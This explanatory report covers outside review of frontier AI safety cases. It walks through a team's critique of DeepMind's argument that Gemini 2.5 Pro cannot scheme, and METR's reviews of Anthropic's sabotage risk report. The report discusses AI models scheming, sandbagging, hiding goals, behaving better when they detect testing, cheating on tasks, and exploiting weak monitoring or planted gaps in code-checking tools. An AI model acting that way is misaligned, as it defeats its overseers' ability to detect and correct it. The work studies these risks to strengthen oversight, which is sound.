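# Independent review of AI safety cases when the system changes up to release

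## What an AI safety case is, and what can change before release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents in those industries between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that checking a design against fixed rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of how they could work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. In the process it describes, a developer writes the case before a major decision, typically a release. A reviewer examines the case, which then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of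 directors or a regulator.

Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a model may go to outside users, or into large-scale use inside the company, only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate for each threshold of dangerous capability the model has reached. The developer is arguing for its own product, so much depends on an independent reviewer, meaning a person or body outside the developer that judges the safety case and did not help write it. That reviewer has to assess an AI system that can keep changing until the day of release.

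### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is a top claim that the system is safe enough by some stated measure. The argument breaks this claim into sub-claims which, if all true, establish it. Evidence supports the sub-claims, and the scope records the setting of use and the assumptions on which everything else depends. The burden of proof is on those making the case, since the reader presumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. Good test results are therefore not a safety case without an explanation of why they are enough.

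Their paper includes a small worked example, which they offer as an illustration and not as a sufficient case. The system is a trillion-parameter model open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI assistant monitors its use and flags suspected misuse to staff. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk in that setting. A risk is unacceptable if the probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ or more per year, which is one such event in ten million years. No test could measure so small a rate directly, so the example uses an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

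The sub-claims define capability "red lines" and state that the model does not cross them. A study of possible dangers supports the choice of risks to consider, and a record of expert consultation supports where the lines are placed. Capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, show where the model is relative to the lines. A forecast estimates how much more capable the model might become in users' hands. If the experts set a line too high, even flawless test results below it do not show that the model is safe.

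The example also includes an assumed margin for improvement: one year of better prompting and supporting software, and further training with about a tenth of the computing power of the main training run. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case.

Safety cases are widely used, but it is uncertain how well they work in general. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective, although most practitioners think they are, and cite critics who fear that they create a false sense of assurance.

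A risk report is similar to a safety case. In it, a developer publishes its assessment of the risk its models pose, but it need not claim that the risk meets a preset target. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the name "risk report" for that reason in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. A risk report also need not coincide with a model's release. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release, though it adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

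People still use the two terms loosely. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) applies the older term, "safety case", to the same pilot. The practical difference for a reviewer is what a negative finding means. An objection to a safety case can show that the system misses its target, whereas an objection to a risk report shows that the developer has misjudged the risk, and someone must still decide how much risk is too much.

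### System, evidence and document

Before release, the system, the evidence about it, and the written argument based on that evidence all change, though not necessarily together.

The system consists of the model's weights and its configuration. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The configuration is everything else that shapes behaviour, including the system prompt, filters, tools, reasoning effort, access rules and monitoring. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights at one point in training. Every test result describes a particular checkpoint in a particular configuration. If the developer trains the model for another week, the earlier results remain accurate, but they describe the older system.

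Evidence can also change when the system does not, as when red-teamers find a way past filters that nobody has changed for a month. The authors can also revise the safety case when neither the system nor the evidence has changed. They might narrow the top claim from all users to a few vetted customers, so that the same tests need to support only the narrower claim. Engineers in other fields expect such revisions; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system.

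Anthropic stopped adding evidence to its pilot on 20 August 2025 and finalized the text 67 days later, on 26 October (Anthropic, 2025). Bowman and colleagues focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began drafting, and discussed later models only briefly.

### What developers change late

An AI system can change even when its model weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "configuration drift", which includes changes to system prompts, filters, tools, memory, rate limits, monitoring thresholds and the rules that route requests to different models. Even a modest change, such as a relaxed filter threshold or one new tool, can materially alter the potential for misuse.

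Many late changes are repairs to faults found late in testing. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes a cycle of testing, fixing and further testing before the decision to release. Anthropic gave more specific reasons for changes when it published its plans for stronger safeguards in October 2024. It planned to update filters regularly as people discovered new jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), adjust the model's prompting when no proper patch was ready, and adapt safeguards for customers it had vetted. Developers probably change tools and reasoning effort for commercial reasons.

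| What changes | What it is | Why developers change it late | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through further post-training | Training after the main run, to shape behaviour | Tests expose a fault that a change of settings cannot cure | Earlier results describe an older checkpoint |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | New wording needs no training, so it makes a quick repair | Refusal rates under the old wording may not carry over |
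| Filters | Classifiers that screen requests and answers | New jailbreaks appear, or the filter blocks too many harmless requests | Tests of the safeguards concern a filter no longer in use |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, access to files or accounts | Probably because product teams finish them close to launch | The model can act where it could only answer, which opens new routes to harm |
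| Reasoning effort | How much computing the model spends before it answers | Probably because the developer settles price and speed close to launch | A higher setting may exceed the capability that testers measured |
| User access | Who may use the system, and with which safeguards | The choice depends on the test results | The assumptions about users may fail |

How much a change matters depends on the argument. An inability case is based on what the model cannot do, so a looser filter hardly affects it, while a new tool or a higher reasoning setting may invalidate its central claim. A case can instead be based on safeguards that contain the model's acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Its top claim then depends on filters, access rules and monitoring.

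Buhl and colleagues expected developers to move away from inability arguments as models improved. One sign of pressure to do so came in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. As inability arguments weaken, safety cases depend more on the settings that developers can change fastest.

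One response, which Buhl and colleagues recommend, is to state in the scope which changes the case covers and which require an updated version. Such rules can miss important changes. In their worked example, the main training run took 10²⁶ computing operations, so the case allows around 10²⁵ operations of further training before it needs an update. A short round of post-training that happened to weaken the model's refusals would use far less than that and would not trigger an update. This would be a problem for a case built on refusals, but not for an inability case, because its argument doesn't rely on them.

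### Testing, review and audit

Outsiders can test a model, review a safety case or audit a developer, and people often use these terms interchangeably. A test measures what one version of a model does under set conditions. Reviewers of a safety case judge whether the evidence supports the sub-claims and whether the sub-claims establish the top claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) does this for an argument that Google DeepMind made public. An audit also covers the company. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit requires deep access to the company's unpublished information.

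A developer's safety case might rely on a filter to block requests for help with chemical weapons. A tester tries to get such requests past the filter. Even if none get through, a reviewer still has to ask whether the test results support the safety case's claims about the filter, and whether the developer will release the same filter that was tested. An auditor still has to read release records and interview staff to learn who has the authority to loosen the filter and whether anyone did so without approval.

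Anthropic's policy separates two of these activities. Outside reviewers of a risk report comment on its reasoning and the level of risk, while another third-party review, held roughly once a year, covers whether the company followed its own procedures. Other sources distinguish the activities less sharply. Buhl and colleagues would have reviewers reproduce selected tests. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and they count a review of Anthropic's pilot report by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, among the first audits at the lowest level. Work at that level typically takes a few weeks to a few months, and work at the next level takes months at least.

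### From first checkpoint to release

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The illustrative timeline below uses his figure to place outside testing and assumes eight weeks between the first candidate checkpoint and release.

| Days before release | System | Evidence | Document |
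|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | First candidate checkpoint | The developer starts its own tests | Outline, with claims carried over from the previous model |
| 42 | Post-training to correct the faults found | Results describe the first candidate | First full draft |
| 28 | Second candidate, with early filters | The developer repeats some tests | Draft cites results from two checkpoints |
| 12 | Near-final checkpoint | **Outside testing begins** | Near-final draft, which its authors expect to change little; **outside review may begin** |
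| 5 | Weights fixed; prompt, filters and reasoning effort still changing | Outside testers report | Authors add the new results |
| 0 | Release to the chosen users | Some tests cover the final configuration | Approved version |
| After release | Filter updates, wider access | Records of real use | **Outside review may still be under way** |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biological capabilities of models, recently had even less time. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release, but according to NPR, it received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

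The timing of reviews of the written argument is less settled. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review of a risk report, its policy is to send the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and to ask for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to work towards having the outside review finished before the board's own, but it does not yet require this, so the reviewers may give their judgement after the board has reached its own.

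These durations do not fit the timeline. Twenty business days is four weeks, so to finish by release, testers would have to start on day 28, more than two weeks before the near-final checkpoint exists. A 30-day review would have to start even earlier. Reviewers who start that early have time to press for changes, but the system they are judging will change again. If they wait until the developer has settled the weights and configuration, they know exactly what they are judging but have no time left to alter the decision.

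Brundage and colleagues offer a partial remedy. An audit conclusion that was accurate when auditors reached it can mislead within days or weeks, so they want each conclusion to come with validity conditions, which state when it holds. If a condition fails, the conclusion no longer applies. Early reviewers can then state what their review covers. This doesn't give late reviewers any more time, and if the developer fixes a serious problem found in the final week, no outsider will have examined the repaired system.

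## How outside reviewers test a safety case

In April 2026 a team of six under Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which explains step by step how they reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind's researchers made the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025).

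Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Together they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case, so the team began with background reading. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team published its objections after one round of review and did not examine a revised case.

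Before any discussion, each member read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that members wouldn't influence one another. Together, these first notes contained many of the concerns that the team later worked out in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of these concerns.

### The argument under review

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had set out with John Rushby in 2021. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. They combined it with a notation called claims-argument-evidence (CAE), in which an argument step links each claim to the sub-claims or evidence that support it. Each step needs a side-warrant, a stated reason why that support is enough to establish the claim. A CAE diagram makes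 it visible when an author has left out this reason, which is easy to do in ordinary prose.

DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developer did not intend. Beneath this, DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness: knowing facts about AI models and how people deploy and oversee them, using those facts to get something done, and seeking out more. DeepMind also claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

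- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a reviewer has to examine them. DeepMind argued that an AI would need stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, and an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. To show that the model lacked the abilities, DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

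The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit for a public safety justification of a frontier model. DeepMind had published the structure of its argument, so outsiders could find fault with individual steps. It had also released its tests as open source and listed several possible weaknesses in the argument.

### Fixing the scope and the system

Reviewers first ask which decision a safety case supports, because an argument good enough for a research paper may be much too weak to justify a release. The reviewers of this case could not tell. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer's short public description of the model, cites the case. However, the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

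The reviewers still judged the case by the standard for a release decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, many of the reviewers' objections concern work that DeepMind had no reason to do yet. The question matters more now because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, below the critical levels. Once a model reaches a tracked level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use, but the framework calls for a safety case only at the critical levels.

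Read literally, the top claim covers every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model, but the supporting argument concerns only scheming. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance, defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

They next tried to establish which system the claim covered. DeepMind's paper did not specify whether "the model" meant the weights alone or also the tools, memory and surrounding software that let it act. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The team built its own model of the system, with eleven components, including the software that assembles prompts, the memory store, the tool gateway, the safety monitors and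 the people who approve actions. By their account, DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model at the core.

This gap affects the safety argument because a model that knows little about its surroundings may learn about them from its prompt or from notes saved in earlier sessions. A test of the bare model in a single session would miss this learning.

### Finding other routes to harm

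The reviewers then made their own list of routes to severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's, which had sabotage of code, research and decisions. They recommend that reviewers write their list before reading the developer's analysis, because people who have seen one list of dangers find it harder to think of others.

In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes a configuration file and submits the change with a plausible summary. The automated checks pass and a colleague approves it. The new settings then set off a cascading failure among Google's cloud customers when load varies in an ordinary way. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code. Stealth and situational awareness would help but are not necessary, so the harm could occur even if DeepMind's tests had measured both abilities perfectly.

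Another scenario involves two generations of models. A misaligned model helps maintain the tools that Google uses to check code for vulnerabilities, and introduces a pattern that makes a tool skip certain files. The gap goes unused until a more capable model exploits it months later. The reviewers rated the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate but rising, and that of the coding-agent scenario as moderate without further safeguards. These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, with no data on how often such events occur.

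The scenarios also help reviewers decide how strict the review should be. Engineers rate a system's criticality by the severity of the possible harm, how exposed people and other systems are to it, and how well someone could control it once it starts. DeepMind had not provided such a rating. The reviewers judged severity to be at the highest level, exposure substantial and control uncertain, and concluded that the case needed the kind of rigour that the car and aviation industries demand of their most critical systems.

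The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to a sensitive system and a failure of the normal controls, not exceptional stealth.

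The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both events contradict DeepMind's claim about human oversight as it is worded, but because they were accidents, they are weaker evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

### Checking the logic and listing defeaters

Two members of the team each reviewed every element of one branch of the argument, then criticized each other's work. They recorded their objections as defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true, and attached each one to the claim it threatened. They published a list of 20 defeaters and credit DeepMind with having already noted ten of them.

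| Claim | Defeater | Who raised it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned | The argument covers only scheming, in one internal setting | Reviewers | Narrow the claim, or argue for the other routes too |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | Prompts, tools or leaked credentials may supply what the model lacks | Reviewers | Justify the required abilities against a model of the deployed system |
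| An AI under oversight would need top human-level stealth | It may act faster than its overseers can | DeepMind | Lower the stealth threshold, or strengthen the claim about oversight |
| AI systems will face oversight as strong as people do | Commercial pressure may lead the developer to weaken it | DeepMind | Limit the claim to settings with specified oversight |
| The stealth tests reflect real-world scheming | They mainly test the bare model | Reviewers | Test the deployed system, or narrow the claim |
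| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | The human results are few and noisy | DeepMind | None given |

The reviewers also objected that DeepMind's argument required the model to lack only one of the two abilities. That is enough if harm requires both, but if one can sometimes suffice, a model that lacks the other may still be dangerous. For example, a model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities, so that the conclusion would depend less on an uncertain theory.

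Some of the reviewers' other objections concerned the notation. For instance, DeepMind had attached test results to claims without an argument step between them. The claims may still be true without that step, but the reader has to work out why, say, hiding one's tracks in a test resembles sabotaging a research project.

A developer can resolve a defeater with new evidence or a narrower claim, or can openly accept the remaining risk. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the near future despite the defeaters it had listed. The reviewers considered the case incomplete because DeepMind neither estimated the risk these defeaters left nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

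A dismissed defeater can become relevant again when the system changes. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that authors record why they included or dismissed each defeater and what assumptions they made. If a developer dismissed a doubt about persistent memory because the model had none, a reviewer could reopen it when the developer added memory.

### Weighing the evidence

A model that fails a test of stealth has provided some evidence that it lacks stealth. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the failure would be if the claim were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison:

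likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks top human-level stealth, and the model fails a task in which it has to sabotage something and hide the traces. Assume, for illustration, that a model without such stealth would fail 90% of the time, and that a model with it would still fail 30% of the time, perhaps because it used the tools badly. Failure is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). Someone who thought the claim as likely true as false would move from odds of 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% probability that it is true.

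The same test result, though useful evidence about the model tested, is almost no evidence for the stronger claim that the whole deployed system, with its memory and tools, lacks such stealth. The bare model might well fail the task even if the deployed system had the ability. If it would then fail 75% of the time, the ratio drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and the probability of the claim rises only from 50% to about 55%.

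The reviewers reasoned this way but published no ratios. They considered the probabilities too subjective, and a more precise ratio would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results carried over to deployment.

The eleven tests of situational awareness also overlapped. Nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, and the reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so nine tests with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 512. But if the nine are essentially one test repeated, the true combined ratio stays close to 2.

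They therefore rated the evidence in words, on a scale from strong confirmation through moderate, weak and mixed to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model performed poorly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The stealth ratings depend mostly on two of the five tests. In one, the model had to cover up its actions from start to finish, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past a monitoring system. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it for reasons unrelated to stealth. The reviewers considered the remaining two weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of these measured whether a model could push people towards bad decisions. According to the reviewers, DeepMind found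 that current models swayed the decision undetected 35% to 56% of the time, but the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

The two members who weighed the evidence said the exercise had made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they could not directly use the resulting ratings. They recommend the exercise only if time permits.

### Building counter-cases

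A decision-maker cannot tell from a list of 20 separate doubts which ones matter most, so the reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system will cause harm.

The reviewers criticized DeepMind's use of tests. A model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and DeepMind had offered no argument to rule this out. Even if a model fails a test without sandbagging, the result shows only that it did not act in a situationally aware way on that occasion. The reviewers also argued that testing a system without understanding its inner workings cannot establish the failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical industries demand. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. This second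 objection would apply to any developer's tests, so DeepMind could not answer it by improving its test suite.

Another counter-case was about human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. The comparison with employees is also weak in places, because many copies of a model can run at once and make the same mistake, and together they may produce more work than people can check. If AI systems help write the monitoring software, a misaligned model could attack the oversight itself.

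The remaining objection was that test results cannot justify a deployment without evidence about how the company works. Reviewers need to know, for example, whether the company controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from interference and gives someone the authority to stop a deployment.

At the end of the project, the team reviewed the doubts they had noted on first reading and found several they had not developed. One was that DeepMind had examined whether the model was able to scheme, but not whether it had any tendency to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* addresses that question with simulated tasks. Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognized they were being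 tested and usually behaved more safely when they did, so the measured rates may be too low.

### What happens when the model changes

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable limits. If a reviewer received a new checkpoint with better planning and a larger memory after two months, they would have no rule for deciding whether the old conclusion still applied.

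The case is at considerable risk of expiring early, because developers want to improve many of the abilities it assumes the system lacks. For example, an agent that understands its situation can complete more tasks by itself, and the creativity and planning needed to act stealthily are also useful in ordinary work. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it and which events should trigger a new assessment.

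Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) includes results from the same tests. The newer model solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, although Google refers elsewhere in the report to five stealth tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached its capability levels for misalignment, but it still had no explicit criteria for accepting this risk. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores how close the model was to a result that Google would have considered unacceptable.

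Some of the reviewers later tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The case was of little use to the company because DeepMind's claim applied to use inside Google and relied on oversight there, which a customer does not acquire with the model. They therefore concluded that DeepMind's "inability" case was really a control case, one that depends on safeguards around the model. They also expect that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems.

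In their replacement argument, Barrett and colleagues claimed that human and automated checks would catch harmful code, but only for one model version, one set of surrounding software and one set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but cannot merge it into the product until the company has tested the new combination. This gives a reviewer a clear limit to check. The design is for an imaginary company, though, and the team had not yet gathered evidence that the checks would work.

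### How much work a review takes

Four person-months of work would take the six reviewers nearly three weeks full time. That is longer than the notice outside evaluators often get before a release, and it covers one round of objections. The reviewers did not settle whether a review could be faster or how many rounds a developer and a review team would need.

The team spent time building a model of the system, listing hazards and rating criticality because DeepMind had not published its own versions. With closer contact, like METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, they could have avoided some of this work by sending the case back early and asking for the missing documents. They would still want reviewers to do some of the analysis independently, because it helps reviewers understand the system and notice what the developer has overlooked.

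AI systems might do part of the reviewers' job. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People had to assess each defeater, and the study tries to automate that step too. Finding more defeaters would have helped only a little with the DeepMind case, because the developer had already published half of those on the reviewers' list without resolving them.

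## Reviewing a draft that is still being rewritten

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked from a published paper, so the text didn't change during their review. A reviewer who starts earlier works from a draft, which its authors may rewrite in response to the reviewer's comments. METR has worked this way on three of Anthropic's risk reports since August 2025. For one of them, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it published separate reviews of the text before and after revision, so readers can see what the revision achieved.

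### What a near-final draft can support

A reviewer can judge the reasoning in a near-final draft much as in a finished safety case, but can't yet judge evidence that hasn't arrived. In the earlier example of a safety case that relies on a filter against chemical-weapons requests, the draft might leave a gap for the test results on the final version of the filter. The reviewer can check whether the planned test covers the right kinds of request and what result the argument requires. If the argument requires the filter to stop 99% of attempts, the reviewer can conclude that this step will hold with a test result of 99% or higher, but not yet that the system is safe enough.

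Reviewers can justify rejecting an unfinished draft sooner than they can justify approving it. When the top claim depends on every sub-claim being true, a single missing section leaves the conclusion open, however good the rest is. A serious fault in a finished section defeats the argument whatever the missing section turns out to contain. A later draft may fix the fault, so a rejection, like an approval, applies only to the draft reviewed.

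Other people can rely on a conclusion about a draft only if they know what it covers. The reviewer therefore needs to state:

- the reference version, which is the exact text reviewed and the exact checkpoint and configuration that it describes;
- the sections still open, and the claims that depend on them;
- the changes that the authors expect to make, and whether the conclusion already allows for them;
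- what would reopen the conclusion, such as a poor test result or a change to a claim that the reviewer relied on.

For the imaginary filter, the reviewer might write that draft 5 supports the top claim for checkpoint 2 with filter version 7, if the outstanding test shows that the filter stops at least 99% of attempts. The planned rewording of the section on user access does not affect this conclusion. A new filter, a new tool or a lower test result would reopen the review.

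### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, when the model was already public. The company assessed the risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined eight ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning the training data of future models, and judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

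METR's official review began the next day, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft with its proposed redactions. The team also received the unredacted text and a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. METR's reviewers could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document, and they asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and a day later METR submitted two reviews for Anthropic to check before publication.

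METR's two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), cover the report's texts of 11 February and 3 March. In both, METR rated the main claims on whether Anthropic had given adequate information, whether its analysis was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not change the report's key conclusion. A "critical" issue would make METR disagree with that conclusion, and METR found none. METR considered the information sufficient for every claim it rated on that criterion.

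| Claim | Analytical rigour | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Risk is also low for other models that the report covers | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Low risk on all eight pathways means low sabotage risk overall | Sufficient | Agree |
| Low risk from underperforming on safety research, poisoning training data, or sabotaging government decisions (pathways 1, 4 and 8) | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
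| Low risk from each of the other five pathways | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 1: Anthropic's standard training is unlikely to produce dangerous, consistent goals | **February: significant issues. March: sufficient** | **February: mostly agree. March: agree** |
| Claim 2: Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 3: the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
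| Claim 4: the model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

Only the ratings for Claim 1 changed. In the February text, Anthropic argued that dangerous goals would most plausibly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR objected that they could also arise in earlier stages of training. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and another significant one, that Anthropic should specify more clearly, and if possible in testable form, which abilities a model would need for sabotage. It also removed six minor issues, leaving six significant and nine minor ones by a count of the issues listed in the two documents.

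Anthropic had six days between receiving METR's draft and returning the report. That is enough time to explain an argument better or add existing information, but hardly enough to run new experiments, which most of the serious objections remaining in March called for. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often the model recognized that it was being tested, and how this affected its behaviour. It wanted measurements of how well the model could hide its reasoning after training to bring out that ability. It also wanted tests that would set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

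Fixing one of the remaining significant issues required little more than a sentence. METR asked Anthropic to state that its conclusion holds only if no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, a condition Anthropic had included in its 2025 report. If another major developer adopted Claude, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker.

Claim 3 remained "uncertain" partly because METR knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. METR did not think such behaviour showed a consistent dangerous goal, but it suspected that other, perhaps worse, behaviour had gone unnoticed.

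### Issues settled in private

Anthropic resolved some of METR's concerns without putting the answers in the report. For instance, Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic told METR something about the cause, and METR dropped the issue. METR had also suggested checking whether the model reasoned openly about cheating when given impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally did, and METR dropped that issue too. Readers can see that both answers satisfied METR, but they cannot see what Anthropic said about the refusals.

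METR disclosed more about another exchange. Anthropic had used Opus 4.5 to scan its reinforcement learning environments for incentives to seek power, and reported that none scored above 18 out of 100. That excluded "a small minority" of environments in which the scan had failed. METR learned that these made up 4% of the environments, and that Anthropic staff had done a basic check and thought they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

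A developer's private answers can also make a reviewer trust a report less. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and described the results as concerning. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

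Readers are better served when a developer's answers to a reviewer end up in the report. Anthropic had declined to give the model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures because it had not brought out the model's full ability. It told METR privately that the score was low, then added information to the March text, and METR removed the issue from its list. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave its other private answers out of the report. It did review the report's five redactions, and found that publishing the redacted text would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

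### Evidence from after the release

Opus 4.6 was already public when METR began its review. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. A reviewer working before release can't have that evidence. METR's work therefore shows how an outsider can review a changing draft, but not how one could clear a model for release.

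Evidence from public use mattered because METR was unsure of Claim 3, and an assessment that finds no dangerous goals is less reassuring if the model can hide its goals. However, a few weeks without visible problems are weak evidence about a model that is deliberately waiting to act. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could in principle go unnoticed for many months after release, though it considered this very unlikely.

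METR relied on public use in its reviews of both the February text and the later one. It submitted both reviews on 4 March, so "February" is the date of the text, not of METR's judgement. A reviewer should give both dates, since they may have learned a good deal in between.

In a post published with the reviews on 12 March, METR (2026) advised readers to use its review of the February text, because that review covered the report as METR had first received it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the March text in content, if not in exact wording. METR said it would publish an updated review if the public version included changes that materially affected its opinion.

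These statements identify the texts, describe the expected change and give the conditions for another review, which is most of what a conclusion about a draft needs. They are less useful to someone who wants to check the result. METR set no date by which Anthropic should update the report and gave no examples of a material change. The public version did not yet include the March revisions, so readers could not compare the two texts. METR's promise also concerned changes to the report, not to the model, and whether the conclusion extends to later models is a separate question.

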